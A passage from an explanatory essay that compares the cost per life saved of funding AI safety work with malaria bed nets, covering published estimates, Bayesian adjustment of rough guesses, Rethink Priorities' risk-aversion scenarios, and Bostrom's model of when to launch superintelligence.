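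### The estimates side by side

An older model from the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Causal Networks Model, assumed that existential risk by 2050 was 7% and that 10,000 researchers working for ten years would lower it by one percentage point. At £50,000 per researcher per year, they would cost £5 billion. The model counted the 9.8 billion people expected to be alive in 2050, each losing 25 QALYs, so a QALY cost about £2. One of its builders later thought the true figure should be 10 to 100 times higher, or £20 to £200. At about $1.30 to the pound, that is $26 to $260, a range that includes the $85 per life-year for nets.

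The table omits estimates that put a monetary value on lives the way governments do, because they concern a different question. One example is the calculation by the economist Charles Jones described by Stanford GSB (2026).

| Estimate | Risk | Share of risk removed | Spending | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum comment, 2017 | 10% in 50 years | 1% | $1 billion | Life | $125 |
| Causal Networks Model | 7% by 2050 | 14% (one percentage point) | £5 billion | QALY | £2 |
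| Lewis, point values | 1% in a century, all causes | 1% | $1 billion a year | Life-year | $4,050 |
| Lewis, reported mean | as above, with ranges | as above, with ranges | $1 billion a year | Life-year | $9,200 |
| Lifland, AI | 10% in a century | 1% | $3 billion | Life | $375 |
| Lifland, funding threshold | not stated | 0.01 percentage points | $100 million to $1 billion | Life | $125–$1,250 |
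| Denkenberger and colleagues | 5.4% in a century | about 0.02% | $6 million | Life | $16–$12,000 |
| Open Philanthropy's last dollar | not stated | 0.05 basis points | $1 billion | Life | $25,000 |
| *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, median researcher | above 20% | 0.0031 percentage points | $6 million | Life | $24 |
| Hazem, present people only | 0.75% | 0.00025–0.0005% | $720,000 | Life | $2,400–$4,800 |

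The table's estimates of the absolute risk removed by $1 billion range from 0.01 basis points for Lewis to 52 for the median researcher in the microdoom estimate, a 5,000-fold difference. The break-even of 0.25 basis points lies well inside this range. The Oxford Prioritisation Project once calculated how much £10,000 would have to reduce the risk to match the Against Malaria Foundation, and its answer converts to about 0.3 basis points for $1 billion. The dispute is about whether AI safety work reduces the risk enough to match malaria nets, since people have known for years roughly how large the reduction must be.

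Counting the rows that favour AI safety is a poor way to settle the question. Several draw on the same small group of people, and two rest on figures that the people who produced them later disowned or thought far too low. None of the rows includes an observed effect of safety work on the risk.

### How the cost changes with the risk and the share removed

For $1 billion and eight billion people, the cost formula reduces to

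**cost per life = $0.125 / (p × r)**

The bold figures are those at which AI safety saves a life more cheaply than nets at $5,000.

| Chance that AI kills everyone (p) | $1 billion removes 0.01% of it | 0.1% of it | 1% of it | 10% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1,250,000 | $125,000 | $12,500 | **$1,250** |
| 1% | $125,000 | $12,500 | **$1,250** | **$125** |
| 10% | $12,500 | **$1,250** | **$125** | **$12.50** |
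| 50% | **$2,500** | **$250** | **$25** | **$2.50** |

The ranking changes where p × r is 0.0025%. Lewis's inputs fall in the cell for a 1% risk and a 0.01% reduction, and the 2017 comment's inputs fall in the cell for a 10% risk and a 1% reduction. Lifland's inputs fall between two cells in the third row, because his figure of $3 billion for a 1% reduction works out to about a third of 1% per $1 billion.

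Any price for nets between $2,500 and $12,500 would leave the same cells in bold. That range includes GiveWell's averages and the $11,000 for a programme that only just meets its current standard. A more precise cost for malaria programmes would help only a donor whose estimate for AI safety lies within that range, as Hazem's does.

### Which disagreements can change the ranking

Lifland's $375 estimate would have to be about 13 times as high for nets to be cheaper. The table changes one of his assumptions at a time, using figures from the surveys, the timing calculation and the other estimates.

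| Change to Lifland's estimate | Cost per life | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|
| One gift in ten raises the risk by as much as the others lower it | $470 | AI safety |
| The 10% risk is spread evenly over a century, and only people now alive count | $940 | AI safety |
| The spending has to last 100 years instead of 30 | $1,250 | AI safety |
| Catastrophes kill 28% of people on average | $1,340 | AI safety |
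| The extra $100 million a year comes on top of 2026 spending, not 2020 spending | $7,800 | Nets |
| The risk is 0.38%, the 2022 superforecasters' median for extinction | $9,900 | Nets |
| $1 billion removes 0.01% of the risk, as Lewis assumes | $12,500 | Nets |

The $7,800 depends on how much was already being spent on AI risk. Spending on the worst risks from AI was about $50 million in 2020, so another $100 million a year would have tripled it. Philanthropic funders expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026, and adding $100 million to that is an increase of about 5%. If returns are logarithmic, the extra $100 million would achieve about a twenty-first as much in 2026 as in 2020. Some correction for this growth seems necessary, but its size depends on when 80,000 Hours made its estimate and how fast returns diminish.

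Only large differences in the estimated level of risk change the ranking. Lifland's estimate favours AI safety for any risk above 0.75%. Replacing the AI researchers' median of 10% in the latest survey with the 5% from the previous one doubles the cost but leaves AI safety ahead. Using the superforecasters' 0.38% or the sceptics' 0.12% makes nets the better choice.

Together, the smaller corrections can also change the ranking. If the spending has to last a century, catastrophes kill 28% of people, and the risk is spread evenly over the period, the cost is about $11,200 per life saved. At that cost, a donor could accept Lifland's 10% risk and 1% reduction and still prefer bed nets.

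Confusing absolute with relative risk reductions can do the same. In another online discussion, one participant estimated that saving a present life by reducing existential risk costs about $9,000, on the more optimistic of his calculations, and concluded that malaria prevention saves about twice as many people for the same money. Someone replied that this must be wrong, because even if reducing existential risk by 1% took a new Manhattan Project, at $26 billion in today's money, saving a life would cost only $325. That figure is correct if the 1% means a whole percentage point. If it means 1% of a 10% risk, saving a life costs $3,250, and if it means 1% of a 1% risk, $32,500. Another participant called the risk reduction behind the $9,000 estimate "pretty vibes-based". The first participant agreed that any such calculation has to be a little like that, because there is little evidence about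 how much a project lowers the risk.

If we start from Lewis's estimate of $132,000 per life, a tenfold change in one assumption isn't enough to favour AI safety. Raising the risk from 1% to 10% lowers the cost to about $13,200. One commenter suggested that the same work would also prevent catastrophes short of extinction, which might multiply its value by ten and so lower the cost by the same amount. Both changes together bring the cost to about $1,300. Lewis thought his figures for the risk, and for how much money can reduce it, were on the conservative side among people who work on the far future. He still doubted that existential risk reduction would be the best choice for a donor who gives little or no weight to creating happy people, although he didn't consider the idea outlandish.

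## Should a donor discount estimates built on guesses and long odds?

A donor who maximises expected value would spend $1 million on a 1 in 20 million chance of saving eight billion people rather than on malaria nets that would save 200.

The main argument for choosing by expected value is that more people live if every donor does it. Suppose 1,000 donors can each fund either a safe project that saves eight people or a long shot with a 1% chance of saving 1,000. If they all choose safe projects, they save 8,000 people, whereas if they all choose long shots, about ten succeed and save about 10,000. Donors who choose safe projects can each be sure of having helped someone, but together they save about 2,000 fewer people.

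That works only if the long shots succeed or fail independently, and donors to AI safety are all betting on the same event. If 1,000 of them give $1 million each, at twice the break-even rate, their $1 billion still has only a 1 in 20,000 chance of changing the outcome. This doesn't matter to a donor who cares only about expected lives saved, but one who liked the rule because it works out well over many bets has less reason to follow it here.

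Long odds alone are a poor reason not to donate to AI safety. People fasten seat belts for trips on which the chance of a fatal crash is below one in a million. But they can use road statistics to estimate how likely a crash is and how much a belt helps, while a donor to AI safety has to guess both the chance of a catastrophe and how much a donation would reduce it.

Critics often compare giving to reduce existential risk with "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and threatens to harm a vast number of people by magic. However unlikely the threat, the stranger can name a number large enough to make paying look worthwhile. The blog Slate Star Codex discusses a version by the journalist Dylan Matthews, in which 10⁵⁴ future lives are at stake and the case for a charity can depend on whether it cuts the risk by a minuscule amount or by one trillions of times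 smaller, which nobody can tell. Slate Star Codex agrees that such arguments are shaky but replies that people worried about AI rarely use them. The objection has even less force if only people alive now count. At most eight billion lives are then at stake, so $1 billion needs at least a 1 in 40,000 chance of saving them to match bed nets, and a smaller chance can't be offset by assuming a larger population.

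### Pulling a guess towards a prior

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued against taking rough estimates at face value. Suppose a donor can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guesses wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. Taken literally, the guess implies that the donor should let the child drown and fund the research instead.

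Karnofsky also compares a new restaurant with three online reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate corrects for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews, at the site's average of 3.66, to each beer's real ones. With the same adjustment, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

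The imaginary reviews act as a prior, meaning what someone would expect before seeing the evidence. Charities don't have reviews to count, so Karnofsky uses the spread of the prior and the likely error in the estimate:

**weight on the estimate = variance of prior / (variance of prior + variance of error)**

The remaining weight goes to the average of the prior. If the two variances are equal, the adjusted figure lies halfway between the estimate and that average. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky.

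This also offers a way to avoid the mugging. Suppose the prior has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that an action has a value of X, with an error as large as the claim. The adjusted value is X / (X² + 1). A claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01, so larger claims count for less.

We can apply the formula to nets at $5,000 per life and to AI safety at Lifland's $375 per life. These estimates equal 200 and about 2,700 lives saved per $1 million. The other inputs are all invented. Suppose a typical serious charity saves 20 lives per $1 million, and the standard error is a factor of 1.6 for nets and a factor of ten for AI safety. Because charities differ by multiples, the calculation uses logarithms and then converts the result back to the average number of lives saved.

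| Lives saved per $1 million | Nets | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 200 | 2,700 |
| Adjusted, if most charities fall within a 100-fold range | 160 | 90 |
| Adjusted, if most charities fall within a 10,000-fold range | 200 | 870 |

The narrower prior shrinks the estimate for AI safety thirtyfold, which puts nets ahead, while the wider one shrinks it threefold, which leaves AI safety well ahead. The ranking changes when the middle 95% of charities span about a 300-fold range, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish the actual range. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay guessed that GiveWell had in mind a 10,000-fold range among charities working on one disease, and Giving What We Can only a tenfold range.

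Toby Ord, who co-founded Giving What We Can, agreed with the basic idea that, for example, someone who scores 150 on one IQ test should expect a lower score on the next. He pointed out that Karnofsky was criticising a way of calculating expected value, and that donors might still be right to maximise it. He also doubted that normal or lognormal curves fit cases like the mugging. In the same discussion, Amodei read Karnofsky as saying that expected value is a fine goal but that explicit calculations are usually a misleading way to pursue it.

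Choosing the option with the highest estimate makes the problem worse, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten causes are equally good, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of a factor of three. The highest estimate will typically be about five times too high. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) doubts that a Bayesian adjustment like Karnofsky's corrects this. The doubt seems fair for AI safety, since a donor who can't estimate the effect of a grant probably can't say much about the right prior either.

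Karnofsky doesn't ask donors to run the formula. He thinks an honest gut feeling often uses more information than a numerical prior. In a follow-up for GiveWell, he suggests requiring a minimum level of estimated cost-effectiveness and then choosing mainly by the strength of the evidence. Bed nets would do well under that rule. AI safety would meet the minimum on many published estimates but rank lower because the evidence for it is weaker.

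### How sceptical does the prior have to be?

The most detailed reply is Kaas's *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, paid for the paper. Kaas warns that if an author has already lowered an estimate because it looked too good to be true, a reader who lowers it again goes too far by counting the same doubt twice. This warning applies more to Hazem, who tried to keep his assumptions modest, than to Lifland.

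Kaas mainly argues that Karnofsky's examples depend on an extreme prior. In some, the estimate lies ten standard deviations above the average, where a normal curve is about 10²² times lower than at its peak. Real charities vary more than such a curve would predict. Kaas quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who points out that vaccinating children in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical lifesaving charity in rich ones.

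Kaas asks how much doubt it would take to favour ordinary aid, treating an estimate as either right or worthless. He compares aid that saves a life for $1,000 with a figure from a talk by Anna Salamon, who estimated that each dollar of AI risk research saves eight people alive now. Aid then wins only if Salamon's figure has less than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. Kaas thinks nobody has grounds for that much doubt, even before counting future people.

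But the threshold is so low only because Salamon's figure is so high. At eight lives per dollar, $1 billion would save everyone alive, which would be possible only if extinction were otherwise certain and the money removed the whole danger. Lifland's estimate of $375 per life would tie with nets if it had a 7.5% chance of being right and the donation otherwise saved no one. A donor who gives it a 5% chance, which isn't extreme scepticism, should choose nets. For the median researcher in the microdoom estimate, at $24 per life, the threshold is about 0.5%. Kaas shows that scepticism doesn't automatically rule out existential risk charities, but ordinary scepticism can still reverse the ranking when only present lives count.

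His other example supports the same conclusion. Astronomers spent about $100 million ruling out an asteroid impact that had roughly a one in a million chance of causing extinction this century. By Kaas's rough arithmetic, that cost about $10,000 per present life saved, in expectation. Even though the search dealt with a well-understood danger and produced a definite answer, it cost about twice as much per life as nets do now.

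The two also disagree about what past failures show. Karnofsky thinks rough calculations would have predicted enormous value for many past actions, few of which worked out. Kaas answers that a few failures are weak evidence against projects given only a 10% chance of success. If five such projects each really had a 10% chance, all five would fail 59% of the time. Fifty failures would be much stronger evidence, but nobody seems to have compiled a list.

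Karnofsky later agreed that his adjustment doesn't defeat the case for existential risk charity. He meant it to count against charities that give no good argument for their impact and rely on the size of the stakes.

### Twelve ways to spend $100 million

The twelve Rethink Priorities scenarios mentioned earlier come from a 2023 study by Laura Duffy, who used them to test how much uncertainty and caution matter. Her study counts everyone over the next 120 to 180 years, so it favors risk reduction more than a present-only view would. She compared nets with a $100 million project to reduce existential risk, and defined each scenario by four parameters.

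The project has either a 20% or a 90% chance of changing the risk. If it does, the chance that the change is for the better is 55% or 90%. A successful project removes between 0.5 and 1,000 basis points of risk per $1 billion, depending on the scenario. If the project backfires, the harm is a fraction of the good it would have done. That fraction runs from 0.1 to 1 in scenarios 1, 2, 9 and 12, and from 0.1 to 0.6 in the others.

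The table combines the first two parameters into the chances of lowering and raising the risk. The last column converts Duffy's results to count only people alive now. Her figures imply that a catastrophe would destroy about 1.2 trillion years of healthy life, while people now alive would lose about 320 billion if it happened today.

| Scenario | Chance of lowering the risk | Chance of raising it | Basis points removed per $1 billion if it succeeds | Average basis points removed | DALYs averted per $1,000 | Present people only |
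|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 9% | 0.5–5 | 0.2 | 13 | 4 |
| 2 | 11% | 9% | 1–10 | 0.3 | 47 | 13 |
| 3 | 49.5% | 40.5% | 0.5–5 | 0.8 | 88 | 24 |
| 4 | 81% | 9% | 0.5–5 | 1.6 | 188 | 51 |
| 5 | 49.5% | 40.5% | 1–10 | 1.5 | 200 | 54 |
| 6 | 81% | 9% | 1–10 | 3.2 | 374 | 100 |
| 7 | 81% | 9% | 5–15 | 7.2 | 844 | 230 |
| 8 | 49.5% | 40.5% | 5–15 | 3.5 | 422 | 110 |
| 9 | 11% | 9% | 50–150 | 6.9 | 806 | 220 |
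| 10 | 81% | 9% | 50–150 | 72 | 8,525 | 2,300 |
| 11 | 81% | 9% | 500–1,000 | 567 | 67,125 | 18,000 |
| 12 | 11% | 9% | 500–1,000 | 55 | 6,320 | 1,700 |
| Malaria nets | | | | | 19.1 | 19 |

For a donor who maximises expected value, nets beat only the most cautious scenario. Scenarios 4 and 5, which remove about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion, are about ten times as good as nets, and scenario 7 is 44 times as good. Duffy calls two options "cost-competitive" if they are less than a factor of ten apart, so nets are cost-competitive with scenarios 1 to 3. That band is generous, since scenario 3 is still more than four times as good as nets.

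She describes scenarios 1 and 2 as extremely plausible, 3 to 5 as plausible, 6 to 9 as possible and 10 to 12 as implausible. The labels reflect how many favourable assumptions each scenario makes, so they don't measure how likely it is. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk about this research, Clatterbuck (2024) says that existential risk researchers typically expect an effective project to remove 0.1 to 10 basis points of risk per $1 billion. That range runs from less than half to 40 times the break-even of 0.25 that applies when only people alive now count.

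If only people alive now count, scenarios 4 and 5 are just under three times as good as nets, rather than ten times. If the risk is also spread evenly over a century, people now alive would lose about 85 billion life-years on average in the catastrophe, and scenarios 4 and 5 fall further, to about 14 DALYs per $1,000. That is below Duffy's figure for nets, though slightly above the 12 life-years per $1,000 implied by the earlier price of $85 per life-year. Scenarios 6 to 9 would still be better than nets.

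### Three reasons to be cautious

Expected value gives a 1% chance of a benefit 1% of the weight of a certainty. Some philosophers think a reasonable person can weigh that chance differently. *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving* separates attitudes to risk from attitudes to ambiguity (unknown probabilities) and examines how each affects the choice of cause. Duffy modelled three kinds of caution, and they don't all favour the same donations.

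Some donors want their own money to make a difference. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization*, Duffy's companion report, describes a choice between a 99% chance of saving ten people and a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The long shot saves 12 people on average and the safer option saves 9.9, but many people would take the safer option because the long shot will almost certainly save nobody.

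Duffy sets the strength of this preference with a similar bet. Someone who maximises expected value would give up a sure way to save ten lives for any chance above 1% of saving 1,000. At the low level of aversion she tested, the chance has to be at least 3%. One simple rule that fits this takes the chance of doing at least as well as each outcome and raises it to the power 1.31. Under that rule, a 1 in 60,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe counts as about 1 in 1.9 million. A 1 in 600,000 chance of causing one counts as about 1 in 460,000, because the rule gives bad outcomes extra weight. A mildly cautious donor would therefore refuse to make a gift that is ten times as likely to prevent a catastrophe as to cause one.

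The usual objection is that this puts the donor's record ahead of the people at risk, who gain just as much no matter who saves them. Kaas notes that donations to political campaigns and medical research work the same way. Almost none of them individually decides an election or produces a cure, yet few people consider them irrational.

Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown odds. Suppose drawing a red ball saves 100 people, and a donor can draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls or from one with an unknown mixture. An ambiguity-averse donor chooses the first urn. Now suppose half of the plausible models imply that a project lowers existential risk by 3 basis points and half imply that it raises the risk by 1. The average is a reduction of 1 basis point. If the donor gives the pessimistic models three times the weight of the optimistic ones, the average falls to zero. Duffy's version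 counts a lower probability of catastrophe as a benefit in itself, whether or not the donor's money turns out to prevent one.

Other donors most want to avoid the worst outcomes for the world. Suppose a dam has a 1% chance of bursting and drowning 900 people, and the money can either repair it or cure ten patients who would otherwise die. Curing the patients leaves nine expected deaths and repairing the dam leaves ten, so a donor who maximises expected value cures the patients. Under the same power rule, the 1% chance of 900 deaths counts as 11.8 deaths, and the donor repairs the dam. This kind of caution favours work to prevent extinction, because it gives extra weight to outcomes in which everybody dies. If the donor instead wanted to be as sure as possible of making a difference, they would cure the patients.

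The next table gives some of Duffy's results. The units differ between columns, so the figures can be compared only within a column. They are approximate because she reports most as rounded powers of ten. The column for making a difference uses low aversion, the one for ambiguity uses the higher of her two levels, and the last uses moderate aversion.

| Option | No caution | Making a difference | Ambiguity aversion | Avoiding the worst |
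|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 19 | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| Scenario 1 | 13 | −8 | −13 | 2.5 |
| Scenario 3 | 88 | −6 | 25 | 13 |
| Scenario 4 | 188 | 32 | 130 | 25 |
| Scenario 7 | 844 | 100 | 630 | 130 |
| Scenario 9 | 806 | −500 | −400 | 130 |

For a donor who wants to make a difference and is even slightly averse to risk, a project with a 45% chance of doing harm if it has any effect is worse than doing nothing. Such a donor should therefore reject scenarios 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 9 and 12. Scenario 9 is one of the worst choices for this donor, even though its expected value is nearly the same as that of scenario 7. How safety work can backfire therefore matters much more to a cautious donor than to one who maximises expected value.

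Ambiguity aversion has a less severe effect. At the lower level Duffy tested, all twelve scenarios stay positive. At the higher level, the four scenarios that combine a 20% chance of any effect with a 45% chance of harm turn negative. Projects that probably work and rarely backfire still beat bed nets by a wide margin.

Duffy used two models for donors who want to make a difference, and they give different results for the safer projects. Scenario 4 is twice as good as nets in the model used for the table, which gives extra weight to larger harms, but only about a tenth as good in the other, which resembles the power rule. Duffy writes that projects with a 90% chance of helping stay positive under slight caution, but her results for the second model put scenario 7 at about −16. That looks like either an error or a sign that the simulation is unreliable for such rare events.

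Duffy's results for avoiding the worst are also puzzling. She writes that this attitude makes existential risk work more cost-effective relative to the other causes, and the dam example shows why extra weight on disasters should help risk reduction. But in her published figures, scenario 4's lead over nets shrinks from about ten times to 1.3 times, and scenario 7's from 44 times to about six.

### The study's limits and what came later

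Duffy lists assumptions that favour each side. In favour of existential risk work, she assumes that every scenario has a positive expected effect, that a backfire never does more harm than a success would do good, and that $100 million has at least a 20% chance of changing the risk. If a typical grant has a 2% chance, even scenario 1 is too optimistic. In favour of nets, she assumes that they certainly have some effect and that their possible harms are small.

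She also leaves out diminishing returns, the timing of the risk and how long a reduction lasts. Diminishing returns apply to both causes but may matter more for AI safety, because spending there has grown so fast since 2023. She compares single causes instead of mixtures of causes, and many of her inputs are guesses. She also found that cage-free campaigns for hens beat every scenario except the three implausible ones if Rethink Priorities' welfare weights are right, and roughly match scenario 3 with much lower weights.

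In November 2023 Duffy corrected the malaria figures in one of the models, but the results did not change appreciably. In a talk the next year, Clatterbuck concluded that donors should look at a project's chance of backfiring as closely as at its possible benefits, unless it removes a great deal of risk per dollar.

Rethink Priorities has since said that it will keep calculating expected values, but will also use theories that allow for risk aversion and look for options that do well under several of them. It has launched a Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks.

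Splitting a gift suits a donor who wants to be sure of achieving something. If two charities each have an independent 50% chance of success, giving to both raises the chance that at least one succeeds to 75%. Splitting doesn't raise the expected number of lives saved, and lowers it if one charity is better than the other. One reader of the Rethink Priorities announcement complained that the fund's spreadsheet used unexplained terms such as "Lexicographic Maximin". Another worried about bias, because half of the research team had been strong advocates for animals while none seemed to have a special interest in global health. This reader had asked an AI model to rank the team's interests, which is thin evidence of bias, but a fund that weighs such different causes does depend heavily on its researchers' judgement.

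## How would advanced AI change what each donation buys?

The published estimates mostly treat a life saved by bed nets as worth the same whatever AI does. But if a net saves a child from malaria next year, the number of years the child gains depends on whether AI then kills the child, cures the child's later diseases, or makes little difference.

If AI kills everyone in five years, a child saved now gains five years of life instead of 40 or more, so the donation does at most an eighth of the good the donor expected. The average person saved by nets would otherwise gain 59 years, which lowers the fraction to about a twelfth. The child also never earns the higher adult income that GiveWell counts among the benefits of nets. Donations that take longer to reach people lose even more of their value. The large Congolese grant pays for nets in 2027–2029, and a child saved in 2029 would have two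 years left if everyone died in 2031.

The loss is this large only for a donor who is sure the catastrophe will happen. With a 10% chance that everyone dies in five years and a 90% chance of an ordinary life, the average gain falls from 59 years to 53.6, a drop of 9%. With a 50% chance, it is still 32 years. Short timelines are therefore a weak reason to stop buying nets unless the donor also thinks that AI will probably kill everyone.

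If AI instead ends malaria and poverty soon, some later health spending becomes redundant. A malaria fund that spends evenly over 20 years would do only 40% of its planned good if the disease disappeared after eight. But a cure in 2033 would be too late for a child who would die of malaria in 2027 without a bed net. A child saved by a net may live to benefit from the new medicine and have a much longer life than GiveWell assumes. A health donor who expects this should give now, and should prefer programmes that prevent deaths this year to ones whose benefits arrive over decades.

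If AI changes little, the usual figures stand.

### A calculator that discounts health giving

The university student who estimated the value of a career in AI safety, using a mistaken 0.75% risk, built these three cases into his online calculator. For a donation made midway through his short career, he gives a 28.5% chance that AGI goes well, a 0.2% chance that it causes a catastrophe, and a 71.3% chance that it hasn't arrived. He assumes that a health donation keeps 10% of its value in the first case, about 3% in the second and all of it in the third:

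**28.5% × 10% + 0.2% × 3% + 71.3% × 100% ≈ 74%**

Saving a life for $4,000 therefore costs the equivalent of $5,400.

Almost all of the discount comes from the 10%, which the student admits he made up. He reasons that AI would have saved the child anyway, except during a short period before its cures reached everyone. That doesn't fit his catastrophe case, in which AI arrives about two years after the donation and kills a child whom the net has kept alive until then. If AI arrives at the same time but goes well, it is too late to save a child who, without the net, would have died of malaria in those two years.

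The child's higher adult income is the benefit most likely to become redundant. It makes up about 30% of the value of a donation for nets in Nigeria, so if AI ended poverty before the child started work, the donation would keep about 70% of its value. Using 70% instead of 10% in the calculator raises the overall figure from 74% to 91% and lowers the cost of saving a life from $5,400 to about $4,400. The 10% would be reasonable for money that reaches people after AI has arrived, when cures are only months away, or for a research project that AI could finish in a week.

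Correcting the student's risk figure to 25% matters less. If a quarter of the cases in which AGI arrives were catastrophes, a donation would keep about 87% of its value.

The calculator doesn't discount AI safety work in the same way, because the student thinks the value of preventing a catastrophe doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. But if only people alive now count, the timing matters, because a later catastrophe takes fewer years of life from them. Short timelines also make some safety grants useless. For example, a scholarship that produces a researcher in 2034 achieves nothing if AGI arrives in 2033. The calculator partly allows for this by ending the researcher's career when AGI arrives.

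### Combining the three cases

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in five years, a 30% chance that it goes well at about the same time, and a 60% chance that it changes little. These probabilities are invented. If lifespans stay as they are, the average person saved by nets gains

**10% × 5 + 30% × 59 + 60% × 59 ≈ 54 years**

At $5,000 per life, $1 billion spent on nets then saves 10.7 million life-years. If AI safety prevents the catastrophe, the 7.5 billion of today's people who would still be alive keep an average of 37.5 years each, on the earlier straight-line assumption, or 281 billion life-years. Dividing 10.7 million by 281 billion shows that AI safety breaks even with nets if each $1 billion lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.38 basis points.

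The table repeats the calculation with longer lives if AI goes well. It assumes that AI does go well whenever safety work prevents a catastrophe.

| If AI goes well, people now alive | Years gained per life saved by nets | Years kept per person if safety work prevents the catastrophe | Break-even, in basis points per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| live as long as they would now | 54 | 37.5 | 0.38 |
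| gain 20 more years | 60 | 57.5 | 0.28 |
| live another 1,400 years | 456 | 1,400 | 0.09 |

Longer lives increase the value of both options, but they increase the value of AI safety work more. This is because a child saved by a net has only a 30% chance of reaching the good outcome, while preventing a catastrophe always leads to it. In the last row, nets save about eight times as many years as they would with ordinary lifespans, while preventing the catastrophe saves 37 times as many.

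That advantage depends on how the safety work succeeds. If it prevents the catastrophe by stopping the dangerous AI from being built, people keep their ordinary 37.5 years but don't get the cures. The break-even in the last row then rises from 0.09 to 3.2 basis points. So for a donor who expects AI to extend lives greatly, it matters whether a grant makes AI safer or stops it from being built.

### When would people alive now want superintelligence?

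The 1,400-year figure comes from Bostrom's paper on when to launch superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). He counts how long people alive now would live and, in some models, how good their lives would be. He sets aside what he calls "arcane" matters, such as digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

Bostrom assumes that superintelligent medicine would lower everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and someone who faced that risk forever would live for an average of 1,400 years. He compares this with the 40 years that people now have left on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy as long as

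**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

which is true for any x below 97%. If success adds only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. The idea that people alive now gain from speed isn't new, since *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to his 2014 book, already includes it.

Few people face a choice between launching today and never launching, so most of the paper is about how long to wait. Suppose the risk is 20% and a year of safety work would lower it to 18%. Waiting a year raises each survivor's chance of living 1,400 years by 2 percentage points, which is worth 28 years. But Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, and each of them loses an 80% chance of those 1,400 years. Averaged over everyone, that loss is also 28 years, so waiting has almost no net benefit.

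In Bostrom's model, people should wait until the risk has fallen to

**(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)**

and then launch. Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work lowers the risk. The next table shows the resulting delays.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch once risk falls to | Delay from 5% risk | From 20% | From 50% | From 95% |
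|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

A reader identified the 14 years in Bostrom's table as a typo for 31. The best delay is short when safety work progresses very quickly, because the danger soon passes, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and progress is slow but not negligible.

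The delay also depends on how much longer people would live. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives the following:

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 60 years | 11 years |
| 80 years | 7 years |
| 1,400 years | 8 months |
| Unlimited | 5 months |

One reader complained that 1,400 years is arbitrary, and that assuming a million would have made an immediate launch best in nearly every case. The table shows that assuming more than 1,400 years makes little difference here. Assuming far fewer does matter, and a donor who expects AI to cure some diseases but not ageing should want the launch delayed for years.

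### The model overstates the cost of waiting

His model gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, whatever their age, which leaves them 40 years to live on average. Among eight billion people, that rate means 200 million deaths a year. The actual number is about 62 million, or 0.8%, because most people alive now are young or middle-aged and won't die for decades.

This makes short delays much longer. With a death rate of 0.8%, a starting risk of 20% and safety work that removes a tenth of the risk each year, the formula gives a delay of 11 years instead of eight months. With a starting risk of 10%, it gives about four and a half years instead of none. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, which shortens these delays somewhat, but the delays are still much longer than Bostrom's. With a starting risk of 5%, the formula still gives no delay.

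Bostrom's other adjustments change the result less. With a starting risk of 50% and the same safety progress, his basic model gives a delay of 9.4 years. If people value each later year 3% less than the year before, the delay rises to 11.3 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the delay falls to 6.7 years, and if people also value the first extra decades of life more than later ones, it rises to 8.4.

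People's ages matter more. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with ten years left, who faces a death rate of about 10% a year, should accept an immediate launch at any risk below 48%. A child with 70 years left should wait until the risk falls to 11%. Real children would gain from waiting even longer than this, because few of them die in the next 20 years. So the children saved by nets have more reason than most people to want a delay. Bostrom argues that policies giving priority to the worst off should bring the launch forward, since the old and the sick can't wait and the poor have less to lose. He adds that people in poor countries, though younger, have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

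His more elaborate models separate the time before anyone can build AGI from a pause between building it and using it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, it falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is about nine months. If people could also choose when to build AGI, the best plan would be to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would.

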